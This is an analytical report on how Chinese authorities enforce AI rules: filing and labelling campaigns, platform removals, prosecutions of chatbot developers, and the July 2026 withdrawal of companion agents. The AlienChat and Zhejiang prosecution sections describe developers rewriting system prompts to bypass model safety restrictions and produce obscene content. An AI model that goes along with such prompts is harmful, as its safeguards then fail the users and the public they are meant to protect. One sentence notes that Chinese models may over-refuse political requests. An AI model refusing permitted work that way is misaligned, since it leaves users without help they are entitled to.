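| National, reported September 2026 | Over 2,400 websites and apps | Over 5.61 million | Over 49,000 | Xinhua |

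The September figures must cover the second phase separately, because a cumulative count could not show fewer items removed than the first phase alone. The second phase targeted false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors, and filing was no longer a listed target. The number of products fell by more than four fifths. Part of the fall may be due to a difference in what was counted, since the first total includes agents and only websites and apps are mentioned in the second.

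If the national total for 2025 includes Shanghai's agents, they made up about three quarters of it. They were probably persona agents, though the 2025 reports don't describe them. The CAC's examples from 2026, as reported by Xinhua, include platforms whose agents had sexually explicit cover images, profile descriptions or dialogue. Persona agents are more likely to have these features than programs that do tasks such as sorting email.

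The first phase of 2026 also removed nine open-source datasets, which the CAC did not name. The removals show that the authorities can get open-source material taken down when a platform in China hosts it. They could presumably have an open-weight model removed from a Chinese download site in the same way.

### When the missing paperwork was the offence

Officials have acted against some companies for skipping the filing system. Feng reports in *China names and shames agents offering unauthorised access to ChatGPT* that in the first half of 2024, officials in Nanchuan, a district of Chongqing, summoned a small studio that ran more than ten websites offering access to ChatGPT and told it to disable the access. The stated offence was failing to do a security assessment. The officials could have argued that offering a foreign model was itself unlawful, but a missing assessment is much easier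 to prove.

Chongqing penalised four AI providers in that half-year. MLex's *China's Chongqing penalizes AI providers for illegal generative services, content violations* (2024) reports that three had offered generative AI illegally and the fourth had spread illegal content.

Shanghai's internet office was more patient in a special enforcement drive that it described in November 2025, according to *China TMT*, a newsletter from the law firm Bird & Bird. The office had local app stores delist 54 apps that used generative AI in breach of the rules. It also rechecked 26 websites that it had earlier ordered to remove functions. Three websites refused to make corrections, and the office penalised them under the 2023 Measures, its first use of the Measures to impose penalties. Another five were first-time offenders, some of which had done no security assessment, while others offered to ghostwrite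 academic papers. The office made these five remove the functions, but gave them advice on filing instead of a penalty.

TechNode had already reported that three Shanghai services were penalised in the 2025 campaign for failing to meet registration requirements. These may be the same three. If so, Shanghai had used the Measures against three websites in more than two years, while it had well over a hundred filed services.

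In September 2026 the CAC published ten cases from around the country in *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026), two of them about AI services. A company in Jiangsu ran two websites as an "API relay", which passes users' questions on to several companies' models through one interface, without having done a security assessment. The local office warned it, ordered corrections and called for strict treatment of the people responsible. A company in Sichuan ran a WeChat mini-program for chat and image generation. It had neither labelled its output nor met the assessment requirements, and the authorities ordered it to take the program offline. The notice doesn't name either company or give user numbers, so it's hard to tell how big they were.

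In most of these cases the authorities cited the missing security assessment rather than a missing filing number. The company needs both, but the difference affects the penalty because the 2018 assessment rules set no fine.

Companies that build on another company's model seem especially likely to be caught breaking the rules by mistake. *企业AI备案了吗？* ("Has Your Company Filed Its AI?"), by 朱 and 吕 (2026), lawyers at Jincheng Tongda, describes a company that added a question-and-answer function to its app by calling a filed model. The company assumed that its supplier's filing covered the app, but local officials disagreed during a special inspection and told it to file or register and correct the problem. The lawyers mention no penalty. They think that writing prompts, arranging workflows or connecting a knowledge base doesn't normally change a filed model's status, so a typical agent start-up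 would need to register its product but not file a model.

On 6 December 2026 the police ministry's cybersecurity bureau published advice to companies, *生成式人工智能安全 需要我们共同维护* (2026), which says that filing is an entry procedure, not proof of safety. The bureau expects the maker of a public app to complete both registration and a security assessment itself, even if the underlying model is filed. The Guangzhou guide to registration does not require an assessment report, so the police might still hold a company to account even if it followed the guide exactly.

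### Labels, content and personal data

Larger companies mostly appear in the notices for reasons other than filing. On 28 April 2026 the CAC announced that three ByteDance products had failed to label AI-generated content properly. *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026) identifies them as the video editor CapCut (Jianying in China), the character app Catbox (Maoxiang) and the image and video generator Dreamina (Jimeng). TechNode reports that they breached the Cybersecurity Law, the 2023 Measures and the labelling rules. The authorities summoned the operators, issued warnings and ordered corrections. They also penalised the individuals responsible, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026). None of the three reports mentions a fine, and the case did not concern filing.

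The labelling rules had been in force for less than eight months. Bird & Bird report that the CAC had already summoned the operators of a batch of apps over labels in November 2025 and had some of those apps removed from stores. So the regulator will enforce a new technical duty quickly, including against one of the country's most powerful technology companies. Labelling is easy to enforce, though, because an inspector can generate a picture, look for the visible mark and check the file for the hidden one. It is harder to check whether an agent asks before it spends money.

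Users have been penalised for missing labels too. TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026) reports that 13,421 accounts had been penalised by February 2026, and OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports that more than 98,000 had been removed by early May. These accounts belonged to people who posted videos and other content, not to companies that offered AI.

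Poor moderation is another common offence. In the second quarter of 2025, Guangdong's internet regulator removed an AI app that had produced vulgar audio and text, and warned its operator. MLex's *China's Guangdong province pulls AI app, tightens Internet enforcement in Q2* (2025) reports that an on-site inspection found inadequate content review, no system for managing cybersecurity and no emergency plan. In December 2025, local authorities warned a chat platform in Rongchang, Chongqing, and ordered it to correct similar gaps, according to MLex's *Chinese AI platform penalized for cybersecurity lapses, illegal content* (2025). Neither report gives a missing filing as the offence.

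Chinese authorities sometimes punish companies by publicising their violations. In May 2025 a national cybersecurity centre named 35 apps that collected personal data illegally, including Kimi and Zhipu Qingyan, chatbots from well-known start-ups with reputations to protect. OECD's *35 AI Chat Apps, Including Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi* (2025) notes that the centre had found the apps on Yingyongbao, Tencent's app store.

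### Platforms and app stores do much of the work

A small office can remove thousands of products by working through platforms, as the Shanghai figures show. In *对市十六届人大四次会议第0462号代表建议的答复*, the city's market regulator (上海市市场监管局) tells a local legislator that the internet office had guided 15 major platforms in removing the 2,700 agents, an average of 180 per platform. The office didn't need to find, visit or sue the people who had made them. It told the platforms what to look for, and they searched their own catalogues and deleted what they found.

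Other local offices combine this with their own checks. According to the CAC, Beijing has platforms inspect themselves while officials patrol, run technical scans and follow up leads. Guangdong adds visits and summonses. Jiangsu opened a channel for complaints about five kinds of violation, and the national office also has a reporting page. Complaints require very little effort from the regulator, and a company that has spent months getting its model approved has a good reason to report a rival that hasn't.

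App stores can block a product before anyone uses it. The deep-synthesis rules have required them to check filings since January 2023. During the first phase of the 2026 campaign, Huawei added a special review of generative AI filings and labels to its store, which suggests that its earlier checks were less thorough. By September, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo had also tightened their stores' vetting of developers, and the stores were rechecking apps they already listed. The CAC may never contact a two-person start-up, but the start-up will have trouble reaching phone users if these stores reject its product.

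Platforms have reason to cooperate because the authorities can also fine them for failing to stop prohibited content. In 2026, ByteDance's video platform Douyin and others improved their detection of manipulated faces and voices for the campaign. ByteDance's own AI apps had been reprimanded that spring. A platform in this position will probably remove a product that may break the rules rather than defend it. The product's maker then has a dispute with the platform but no official decision to challenge.

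According to CGTN's report on the 2025 campaign, the CAC also tells local offices to cut off a product's marketing and traffic. An app that can't advertise or appear in search results may fail even if it is never banned.

This method works less well on websites. A WeChat mini-program disappears when Tencent removes it, but a website needs no app store. Officials therefore had to deal directly with the operators in Nanchuan and Jiangsu, and three of the Shanghai websites refused to comply. The authorities need help from telecoms regulators to shut websites down. In the second quarter of 2025, Guangdong's internet offices and the provincial communications administration together shut down 27 illegal sites of all kinds.

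To use the same method against autonomous agents, the authorities would have to give platforms something they can check. An app store can compare a filing number with the public list in a few minutes, but it can't tell from an app's description whether the app will make purchases on its own. Stores could require a declaration from every developer and remove apps after complaints, or they could refuse any agent without a number that the CAC grants only after testing. The second option would be stricter, but officials would have to do the testing.

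### Few fines

In the second quarter of 2025, provincial and local authorities in Guangdong summoned 87 online platforms, issued 19 warnings, fined 12 operators and removed 42 apps. These numbers cover internet enforcement in general, so fines for AI services were at most a small part of them.

The ten cases from September 2026 allow a closer comparison because one regulator published them together. Six ended in fines, for cases involving a hacked website, a malicious program, stolen documents, hospital data at risk, the collection of customers' facial data, and data sent abroad. Managers were also fined in two of these cases. The two AI companies were not fined, and neither were two companies with lesser privacy violations. Since the CAC and its local offices are willing to fine companies, a general reluctance to do so doesn't explain the mild treatment of the AI cases.

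The rules explain much, but not all, of the mildness of these penalties. The 2023 Measures set no fines of their own, so the warning in Jiangsu was close to what the law allowed. However, the ByteDance notice cited the Cybersecurity Law, which does provide for fines, and the reported penalties were still limited to warnings and measures against individuals.

One of the few fines with a published amount came from a different agency, the national market regulator. It fined a Shanghai company 62,692.70 yuan (about 9,000 dollars) for running a fake ChatGPT on WeChat and charging people to talk to it, according to SIA's *China fines firms for fake ChatGPT and DeepSeek services*, which relays a South China Morning Post report. The company had violated the law against unfair competition by posing as OpenAI. That law would not have applied to a company that failed to file its service but did not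 mislead users about it.

### Weak enforcement, or firms that comply early?

These mild penalties can be taken as a sign that enforcement is weak. A company in Shanghai could skip its security assessment, wait to be discovered, remove the function and pay nothing. If the three websites that refused to comply were among the 26 that officials rechecked, roughly one in nine had ignored an order. Chongqing acted in 2024 against websites that resold access to other companies' models, yet the Jiangsu company was doing much the same two years later. The CAC also put missing filings at the top of its 2026 campaign, which it probably would not have done if nearly everyone had filed.

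The other reading is that most companies comply before anyone needs to punish them. A company that depends on app stores and investors can't afford to be delisted, so a warning may be enough. Filing numbers give this some support. 朱 and 吕 put the totals at 868 filings and 530 registrations on 30 April 2026, when the campaign was just beginning. Together with MLex's totals for the end of 2025 and the CAC's for the end of October 2026, this gives the monthly pace before and after:

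| Period | Filings per month | Registrations per month |
|---|---|---|
| January to April 2026 | 30 | 24 |
| May to October 2026 | 63 | 71 |

Filings doubled and registrations tripled after officials began looking for companies that had not filed or registered. The campaign may not explain the whole increase, because the number of AI products was growing anyway and local offices were processing applications faster. Some of the filings completed in May and June must also have been submitted before the campaign started. But registrations grew fastest in September and October, about when one would expect registrations from companies that had applied under pressure in early summer.

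Completing the paperwork also achieves only limited compliance. In its advice, the police bureau describes companies that buy security equipment and leave it unused, or announce internal rules and never apply them, and calls this the most common illusion of compliance. It warns that internal rules may count against a company that can't prove it followed them. The bureau has an interest in stressing such failures because its officers carry out the inspections, but those officers also see companies from the inside, which the lawyers and the app stores mostly don't.

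Each reading is probably right about a different group of companies. Large firms with known products and offices in Beijing or Shanghai file early and correct themselves when summoned. Small operators with a website and little to lose wait to file until someone finds them. A ban on autonomous agents would face the same division, except that large firms would have to give up a valuable product rather than just file paperwork. There is no record of how they would respond to that, because the authorities have so far asked them to fix their products, not abandon them.

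### What the official counts leave out

The totals include only the violations that somebody found. If platforms removed 14,000 products in 2026, that figure doesn't show whether China had 15,000 offending products or 150,000. The gap between violations and removals must be very large for unlabelled content. China produced more than 2 billion AI-generated audio and video clips in 2025, according to Xinhua, and the enforcement drive reported in February 2026 removed 543,000 items. Many of the clips were surely labelled, but nobody has published the share.

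The number of products dealt with in the first phase grew fourfold between the 2025 and 2026 campaigns. The increase alone doesn't show whether companies behaved worse or inspection improved. By 2026 there were also more AI products, labelling had become compulsory, and the CAC was also looking for missing filings, any of which could have raised the count.

The CAC's word for its results, *chuzhi*, is also vague. It means that the authorities dealt with a product, which can mean anything from permanently banning it to ordering a label. The notices don't break the 14,000 down by violation, so readers can't tell how many products had skipped the filing system. They also don't show how many soon returned under another name. Local offices and platforms report these numbers partly to show that they took a campaign seriously, and deleting thousands of chatbot characters looks better in such a report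 than completing one difficult investigation.

The record contains almost no cases about autonomous agents. In the cases that regulators described in any detail, the offence was a missing assessment, a missing label, bad content or careless handling of data. None involved software acting without its user's approval. Services that are not offered to the public would be the hardest to find, and these counts would not include a company that uses an agent only internally, for example to pay invoices.

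## Prosecutions and penalties against individuals and small developers

When small developers break the AI rules, a platform usually just deletes their product, but a few developers have gone to prison. In the two best-documented prosecutions, courts jailed eight people who had built or run AI chat services. Both cases concerned pornography, and neither court convicted anyone of failing to file.

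### AlienChat

AlienChat was a companion app that a small Shanghai company marketed to young people as a source of intimacy and emotional support. Its characters were persona agents that ran on foreign models because the company had none of its own. Cao (2026) reports in *AI software under lens for facilitating porn talk* that the app launched in May 2023 and reached the major app platforms a month later. By April 2024 it had more than 116,000 registered users, including about 24,000 paying members, and the company had collected over 3.63 million yuan (about 520,000 dollars) in fees.

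That month, users reported the app to the authorities. Police arrested two people, the main developer and operator, and the service stopped (Beijing News, 2026, *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判*). The press calls them by the pseudonyms Wang and Li.

Users of the app had produced over 4 million segments of conversation, according to 网易's *大量用户跟AI聊天内容“涉黄”，App开发者、运营者被判刑* (2026), a report from the Southern Metropolis Daily. This was far too many for the police to read, so investigators picked 150 paying users at random and examined 12,495 segments of their chats. They classed 3,618 segments, or 29 percent, as obscene, and these came from 141 of the 150 users. The sample left out non-paying users, about four fifths of the total, so it can't show how much of the app's whole output was obscene. Prosecutors didn't need that figure, because the number of obscene segments, the number of paying members and the income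 were each well above the threshold for a crime.

The dispute was mostly about the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. The court found that Wang and Li had repeatedly rewritten theirs to get around the model's restrictions, and that the instructions expressly permitted sexual content. It held that the model would not have kept producing obscene material without those changes. The app had a review system, but Zhang (2026), in *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial*, reports that it checked only the characters' backgrounds and not the conversations.

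In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court sentenced the two defendants for producing obscene material for profit, one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months. Both appealed. Wang's lawyer, Zhou Xiaoyang, said his client had changed the prompt to make the characters livelier and more responsive to users' emotional needs. According to the South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case*, Zhou also argued that the foreign models of the time tended to produce pornographic answers anyway, that the chats were private and that users had steered them toward pornography.

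The appeal court first heard the case on 14 January 2026 and adjourned because the judges wanted the technology explained. Zhou had asked for expert witnesses and an experiment to test whether the same prompt would always produce pornography. At the second hearing, on 21 May, an expert chosen by the court testified on questions such as whether large language models have obvious defects.

In its final ruling on 3 December 2026, the Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court upheld both sentences but changed the offence to "producing and disseminating" obscene material for profit. Zhou confirmed this to the Yangtse Evening Post in *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026).

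The added word could matter to other developers. The first court had accepted that one-to-one chats did not amount to dissemination. If the appeal court disagreed, any service that sends obscene answers to paying users one at a time might count as disseminating them. But the judges may have relied on something else, such as the popularity rankings and the rewards for character authors that the company used to attract users. News reports of the ruling name the new offence but don't give the court's reasons.

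The authorities seem to have been sure that Wang and Li were criminals well before they agreed on the offence, which changed at each stage of the case. Police opened it as illegal use of information networks but detained Wang for producing obscene material. Prosecutors approved the arrest for the network offence and for producing and disseminating obscene material, but later charged only dissemination. The first court then convicted the two of production.

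### What the missing filing contributed

AlienChat had no filing. According to Cao, the court said that the defendants, as industry insiders, knew about the 2023 Measures but neither completed a security assessment nor filed with the regulator.

The defence replied that the app was older than the Measures and that such technology takes time to refine. The first part is true, but the Measures took effect in August 2023 and the app ran for another eight months. (The South China Morning Post's report at one point puts the arrests four months before the Measures, which would have made this a much better defence. Elsewhere the same report dates them to April 2024, as the others do.)

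The missing paperwork made the defendants look careless about rules they knew. The court also drew on the Measures for a harder question, whether someone who writes instructions for a model "produces" what the model later writes. Zhang reports that the court cited the Measures in holding that providers bear a producer's responsibility for generated content. The Measures, which the CAC and six other agencies had written for regulatory purposes, thus helped support a prison sentence.

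Still, the criminal charge depended on the content of the chats, not on the missing filing. If AlienChat had obtained a filing number and then produced the same chats, prosecutors could have brought the same charge, though its developers might have found it easier to argue that they had meant to comply. If it had skipped the filing but kept its chats free of obscene content, it would probably have faced a warning or removal from the app stores. Zhou argued that a start-up deserved a warning or advice on corrections in any case, which is how Shanghai's internet office treated first-time offenders in 2025.

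The South China Morning Post, citing Beijing News, reports that some other developers responded to the prosecution by expanding their lists of sensitive words, strengthening their filters and inviting users to test them.

### Six developers in Zhejiang

The second case came from Yuyao, a city in Zhejiang province. Legal Daily's *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026) describes the main defendant, Zheng, as a former core AI programmer at a large Chinese games company. In July 2024 Zheng came across a foreign pornographic chatbot and decided to build something similar. He recruited a colleague and people he had met online, and the group of six bypassed the safety restrictions of an existing model. Users paid to choose a character, exchange sexual messages with it and then generate images.

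The group launched the service in January 2025 on a platform outside China, but police still opened a case that July after finding leads, according to Legal Daily, and had arrested all six by September. The service had generated more than 370,000 still images and 6,000 animated ones. Investigators checked a random sample of 12,500 stills and all the animations, and classed over 9,000 of the stills and over 5,000 of the animations as obscene.

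The court fined the six and sentenced them to prison terms ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months for producing obscene material for profit. None of them appealed. Together they had taken in only 24,000 dollars, less than a twentieth of AlienChat's income, so running a small business did not guarantee a light sentence. Legal Daily's account doesn't mention filing.

Zheng's side argued that the users chose the characters and typed the requests. The court answered that users could act only within a framework the defendants had built, so the defendants had real control over the output and had caused it. Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, had objected to similar reasoning in the AlienChat case. Yan thinks a developer supplies a tool and at most helps users make pornography, and questions punishing the helper when nobody charges the users. Both courts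 avoided that difficulty by treating the developer as the producer.

This reasoning could apply to autonomous agents. If a developer removed the step where an agent asks for approval before paying, and the agent then used a stranger's card, the developer could hardly defend themselves by pointing out that a user typed the original request. But the developer must have caused an illegal result. Making pornography for profit was already a crime in China, whether a person or a machine produced it, while an agent acting without approval is not in itself a crime.

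The judge in the Yuyao case, Zhu Zhanglin, also warned against simply counting files. Because a model can quickly generate thousands of images, Zhu wants courts to discount inflated totals and to distinguish closed chats from public distribution. Agents would raise the same problem. They can take hundreds of small actions in an hour, so a law that set penalties by the number of unapproved actions could produce absurdly harsh sentences.

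### Resellers and sellers of tools

People who resold access to ChatGPT in 2024 received much lighter penalties. The Chongqing studio that had skipped its security assessment only had to disable access. Chinese businesses called studios are often sole traders, so this may be close to a penalty against one person. Feng reports that the authorities punished several website operators in the first half of that year for offering unauthorised access to services like ChatGPT. Some developers and companies were using virtual private networks to reach unregistered foreign services.

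Resellers could also lose their product without any action by Chinese officials, because OpenAI began blocking access to its API from China on 9 July 2024. The CAC still treated AI services offered without the required procedures as part of its regular work. Its review of that year's enforcement covers them alongside misuse of AI and privacy violations by apps, according to MLex's *China Internet regulators targeted app-data violations, AI in 2024* (2025).

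DoNews' *上海首例AI伪造签名盗用算力案宣判* (2026), a brief that the outlet labels as machine-written, reports that the Xuhui court convicted a later reseller, named Zong, on 2 November 2026 of illegally obtaining computer data. Zong had got past the protections of a platform that offers several companies' models, called its interface more than 290,000 times without permission and resold the answers cheaply through a private website, making a profit of about 34,000 yuan. The court sentenced Zong to three years in prison, suspended for three years, and a fine of 40,000 yuan. The Jiangsu relay company got only a warning. Both sold access to models on the open web, so the difference is presumably that Zong stole the service.

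Courts have also convicted individuals who sold AI tools and tutorials for making pornography, according to the OECD's *AI Systems Used for Large-Scale Production and Distribution of Obscene Content*, another machine-written summary. If the summary is accurate, a person who runs no service can still be punished for equipping others. A ban on autonomous agents could likewise punish people who sell ready-made agents or courses on building them, but only if running such an agent were first made a crime.

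The four main cases have a good deal in common:

| Case | How the authorities found it | Legal ground | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlienChat | Reports from users | Obscenity law | Four years; 18 months |
| Zhejiang | "Leads", not explained | Obscenity law | Three years and one month to three years and ten months |
| Chongqing studio | Not stated | No security assessment | Summons; order to cut access |
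| Zong | Not stated | Illegally obtaining computer data | Three years, suspended; fine |

All of these people offered a service to the public, and the three whose business is described in any detail took money for it. That made them easier to catch, because customers can complain, payments leave records, and strangers have to be able to find the seller. In Zong's case, the platform also received more than 4 million accounts from the same internet address, which was easy to notice. A programmer who uses an agent only for her own errands is harder to catch, because she has no customers and her traffic looks like any other user's.

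### Which crimes could reach a developer

Since the CAC can't create a crime in its own rules, prosecutors who wanted to jail somebody over an unfiled or autonomous agent would have to use an offence that is already in the Criminal Law, unless the legislature added one. These are the likeliest candidates:

| Offence | Main conditions | Longest prison term | Could it cover an autonomous agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
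| Obscene material for profit (Article 363) | Obscene content and a profit motive | Life | Only if the agent makes or spreads such content |
| Illegally obtaining computer data (Article 285) | Taking data by intrusion or other technical means | 7 years | Only if the agent is used for that |
| Refusing network security duties (Article 286-1) | A service provider ignores an official order, with serious consequences | 3 years | Possibly, if it is a public service |
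| Illegal business operations (Article 225) | A serious breach of national rules on business | 15 years | Only once such rules restrict agents |

Article 286-1 comes closest to making it a crime to defy the regulator. However, it applies only when a provider neglects a duty set by a law or a State Council regulation, and the duty to file is set by the CAC's own rules. A prosecutor would have to find a related duty in the Cybersecurity Law. Nobody appears to have tried this against the three Shanghai websites that refused to make corrections.

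Article 225 would be more useful for a ban. It punishes serious breaches of "state provisions", which the Criminal Law defines as measures of the national legislature and the State Council, so breaking a CAC rule isn't enough. But if the State Council issued a regulation requiring a licence for autonomous agents, prosecutors could plausibly charge unlicensed sellers with illegal business operations without the legislature creating a new crime. The leadership could therefore threaten sellers with prison sooner than the CAC's limited powers suggest. Article 225 would not cover a programmer at home who isn't running a business.

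Officials can also punish individuals without going to court. They can fine them under the Cybersecurity Law, and they penalised the people responsible in the ByteDance labelling case.

### Can an individual file without a company?

Formally, a private individual can be a provider. The 2023 Measures include individuals in their definition of a provider, as does the 2024 draft of the national testing standard (in CSET's translation). Han Kun lawyers 贾 and 龙 (2026) note in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评* that the draft companion rules didn't limit providers to legal persons either.

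The forms suggest that individuals cannot complete an algorithm filing, because applicants must supply a business licence and details of a legal representative and a responsible employee. A student working alone would have none of these. It is unclear whether any local office would accept a substitute such as an identity card, and no individual is known to have completed either the algorithm filing or the large-model filing. China's ordinary website filing, however, accepts individuals with non-commercial sites, so the authorities could design an AI form for them if they wanted to.

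An individual developer can get around the problem by starting a business. A sole trader in China gets a business licence without setting up a company, and a one-person company has both a licence and a legal representative. Like everyone else, the developer would then need to complete the full large-model filing for a public model of her own, or the lighter registration if she built on a model that somebody else had filed.

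Many individuals avoid having to file themselves by publishing on a platform. Someone who creates a chatbot character in a large company's app relies on that company's filing, and the company can delete the character at any time.

The present rules may already work somewhat like a ban for individuals. A person without a business must file before offering a chatbot that could sway public opinion, but may have no way to file. The CAC could put individuals who offer agents in the same position by extending the filing duty to agents without changing the form. That change would burden hobbyists who share their work much more than companies, and would not affect people who keep their agents to themselves.

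### People who only run a model for themselves

None of the published prosecutions and penalties described here involved someone who only built a model or ran one privately. A systematic search of court records and local police notices might find such a case.

The closest evidence is how the authorities treated AlienChat's users. Investigators had chats they considered obscene from 141 paying members, whom they could presumably have identified from their accounts and payments. The South China Morning Post's report indicates that the users were not charged. Article 363 would not have applied to them anyway, because they had no profit motive. It also would not apply to someone who generated such material at home and showed it to nobody.

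The lack of cases has several possible explanations. The filing rules don't apply to private use, so most people who run a model at home have broken no AI rule. The police may never learn about those who do something illegal with one. Some cases may also be unknown because Chinese courts publish only part of their judgments and a warning from a local police station may never be made public. Even the AlienChat verdict of September 2025 drew little attention until Beijing News wrote about it the following January.

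A nationwide drive against private users would be hard to keep quiet, though, because it would affect a great many people, including those who run the open-source agent OpenClaw on their own computers. The lack of reports is therefore reasonable evidence that no such drive has taken place. It is much weaker evidence of how the authorities would behave under a ban, because until now they have had no rule against private agents to enforce.

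## The withdrawal of companion agents in July 2026

The AlienChat arrests ended one companion app. In the summer of 2026, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance removed chatbot characters from three of China's best-known AI apps in about two weeks, although new rules on AI companions allowed them to keep offering such characters to adults. These were persona agents, not autonomous ones, but a whole type of product still disappeared from the largest apps without a ban.

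### What the companion rules require

The CAC and four other agencies, including the police ministry, issued the companion rules on 10 April 2026, effective 15 July. The law firm City-Yuwa translates all 32 articles into Japanese in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The rules apply to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of speaking to offer the public sustained emotional interaction. Customer service bots, question-and-answer tools, work assistants, and services for education or research are exempt unless they involve such interaction. The agencies narrowed the rules before adopting them, as happened with the 2023 Measures. The draft of December 2025, which Huanqiu republished, had covered any "emotional interaction" and listed no exemptions in its article on scope.

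These rules allow an adult to have an AI girlfriend. Article 8 forbids providers from indulging users so much that they become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer, and from manipulating them into unreasonable decisions. Article 10 forbids providers from making it a goal of their service to replace social contact or create dependence. Article 6 encourages companies to develop companionship for the elderly.

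Article 14 does, however, bar providers from offering anyone under 18 a virtual partner or relative, and it requires a parent's consent before a child under 14 uses any other service of this kind. The agencies therefore used a departmental rule to prohibit a type of AI product for a large group of people. They cited several statutes and the State Council's regulation on protecting minors online, which probably gave them the legal grounds they needed. They would have no comparable regulation to cite for keeping autonomous agents from adults.

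Providers who keep offering companions have a lot to do. They must:

- identify minors and move them to a special mode with time limits and parental controls
- collect each user's age and the details of a guardian or emergency contact
- remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and warn those who seem dependent that they are talking to an AI
- step in when a user appears suicidal or faces a serious financial loss, and alert the guardian or emergency contact
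- let users leave easily, and copy or delete their chat histories

A provider must also assess its service's safety and report to the provincial internet office when it launches a companion, adds companion features, or reaches either 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. It must file its algorithm under the 2022 rules, and the CAC's offices check the filed documents every year. App stores must verify both the assessment and the filing.

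The fines are small. Where no other law sets a penalty, officials begin with a warning, an order to correct the problem or a halt to new registrations. If the company refuses to comply or the case is serious, they order it to stop the service and can fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The maximum rises to 200,000 yuan (about 30,000 dollars) if someone's life or health has suffered.

*China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, concludes that the rules probably do not cover internal use, research, or providers based abroad.

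### Three apps in two weeks

By early July, Shanghai's internet office had briefed nearly a hundred major platforms on the rules and pressed them to verify minors' identities and guard against emotional dependence, according to 羊城晚报's *豆包、千问：7月15日，智能体功能将下线* (2026). The office had announced on 26 June that it had secured the removal of more than 14,000 agents in the 2026 campaign. The CAC's national total for the campaign's first phase was also just over 14,000 AI products, so Shanghai's agents may have made up nearly all of it, unless the two offices counted differently.

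Tencent acted first and removed the agents from its Yuanbao app on 30 June. ByteDance told users of Doubao, the country's most popular chatbot, on the evening of Friday 3 July, and Alibaba told users of Qwen the next morning. The details below come from 羊城晚报, Southern Metropolis Daily's *元宝、豆包、千问下线智能体功能，AI拟人互动新规将施行* (2026) and Chen (2026), in *Are we human?*

| App | Date of removal | Stated reason | What happened to users' records |
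|---|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | 30 June | None reported | Chats hidden at once, then cleared under the platform's data rules |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 10 July for humanlike and user-made agents, 15 July for the rest | "Function upgrade and maintenance" (for 10 July) | No access after removal, so users had to save what they wanted beforehand |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 15 July | "Product function adjustments" | Users could view and save them until 15 October |

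Neither of the stated reasons mentions the companion rules, though Doubao's closing date was the day the rules took effect. Some reports added that ByteDance would permanently delete the data on 15 October, but its notice was vaguer. According to 凤凰网's *豆包智能体将于7月15日下线，官方建议提前完成备份* (2026), ByteDance said that after that date it would handle the data under its privacy policy and users could no longer view or recover it in Doubao.

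Nobody outside ByteDance knows how many characters it switched off. In 2024, Doubao had more than 8 million agents and 26 million monthly users. Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) reports that Doubao had 382 million monthly users by June 2026, but ByteDance had not published a newer count of agents by then.

The companies also removed tutors and assistants that users had set up for particular tasks. The rules exempt such tools if they don't involve sustained emotional interaction. Southern Metropolis Daily asked Alibaba and Tencent whether the tools would return but had received no answer when it published. The companies kept their general assistants, as Just Security notes.

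### Why they dropped a feature they could have kept

Some observers give commercial reasons for the withdrawal. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, said that platforms were cutting off companion agents because the agents carried high risk for low returns (The Star's *Beijing edict leaves Chinese with virtual lovers heartbroken* (2026), a Bloomberg report). Liu Dingding, a veteran internet commentator, similarly told Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*, that the motives were safer compliance and less investment in a business with limited commercial prospects. Neither man speaks for ByteDance or Alibaba, and the two companies did not immediately respond to Bloomberg. But the explanation fits ByteDance's business at the time. Doubao had been largely free, and the company had just introduced subscriptions of up to 500 yuan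 a month for coding and productivity tools.

Low returns can't fully explain the withdrawal, because ByteDance kept a separate companion app, Maoxiang, and sent Doubao's users there.

A likelier explanation is that companions endangered the rest of Doubao. The fine hardly mattered, since 200,000 yuan is what 400 subscribers on the most expensive plan pay in a month. But officials can stop an app from registering new users, and an app store that finds a violation may remove the app. The store can't remove just one feature, so by keeping its characters ByteDance would have put an app with 382 million monthly users at risk for the sake of a minor feature. ByteDance would lose far less if Maoxiang were removed.

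Compliance would also have been more expensive in a general chatbot. Children and adults both use Doubao for everyday tasks such as homework and recipes, so ByteDance would have had to identify the minors among everyone who might open a companion. An industry source told Yicai (2026), in *豆包、千问同步下线智能体功能，网友不满平台动作“一刀切”*, that these apps had too many user-made agents, of too many kinds, to review as fully as the regulator required. Spending one minute on each of 8 million characters would take about 133,000 hours, or a year's work for more than 60 people. That review would cover only the characters' descriptions, but the AlienChat prosecution had concerned conversations.

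The companies also didn't know exactly what would count as compliance. Yicai reported on 4 July, eleven days before the rules took effect, that the authorities had not yet published detailed standards or an implementation plan. Just Security calls the phrase "sustained emotional interaction" murky and notes that the rules leave much of the judgment to providers. A language tutor that remembers its pupil's exams and asks how they went might qualify. A company could avoid making that judgment by removing every customised agent, which probably explains why harmless tools were withdrawn too. Chinese models may refuse too many political requests for the same reason.

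It is also possible that officials privately told the companies to do this. Three competitors reached nearly the same decision within days of each other, and Chinese regulators often give instructions in meetings rather than in writing, but no report describes such an order. Maoxiang and Xingye, a rival app from the AI developer MiniMax, survived, which makes a secret ban on companions in general less likely but doesn't rule out a private request to keep them out of the biggest general-purpose apps.

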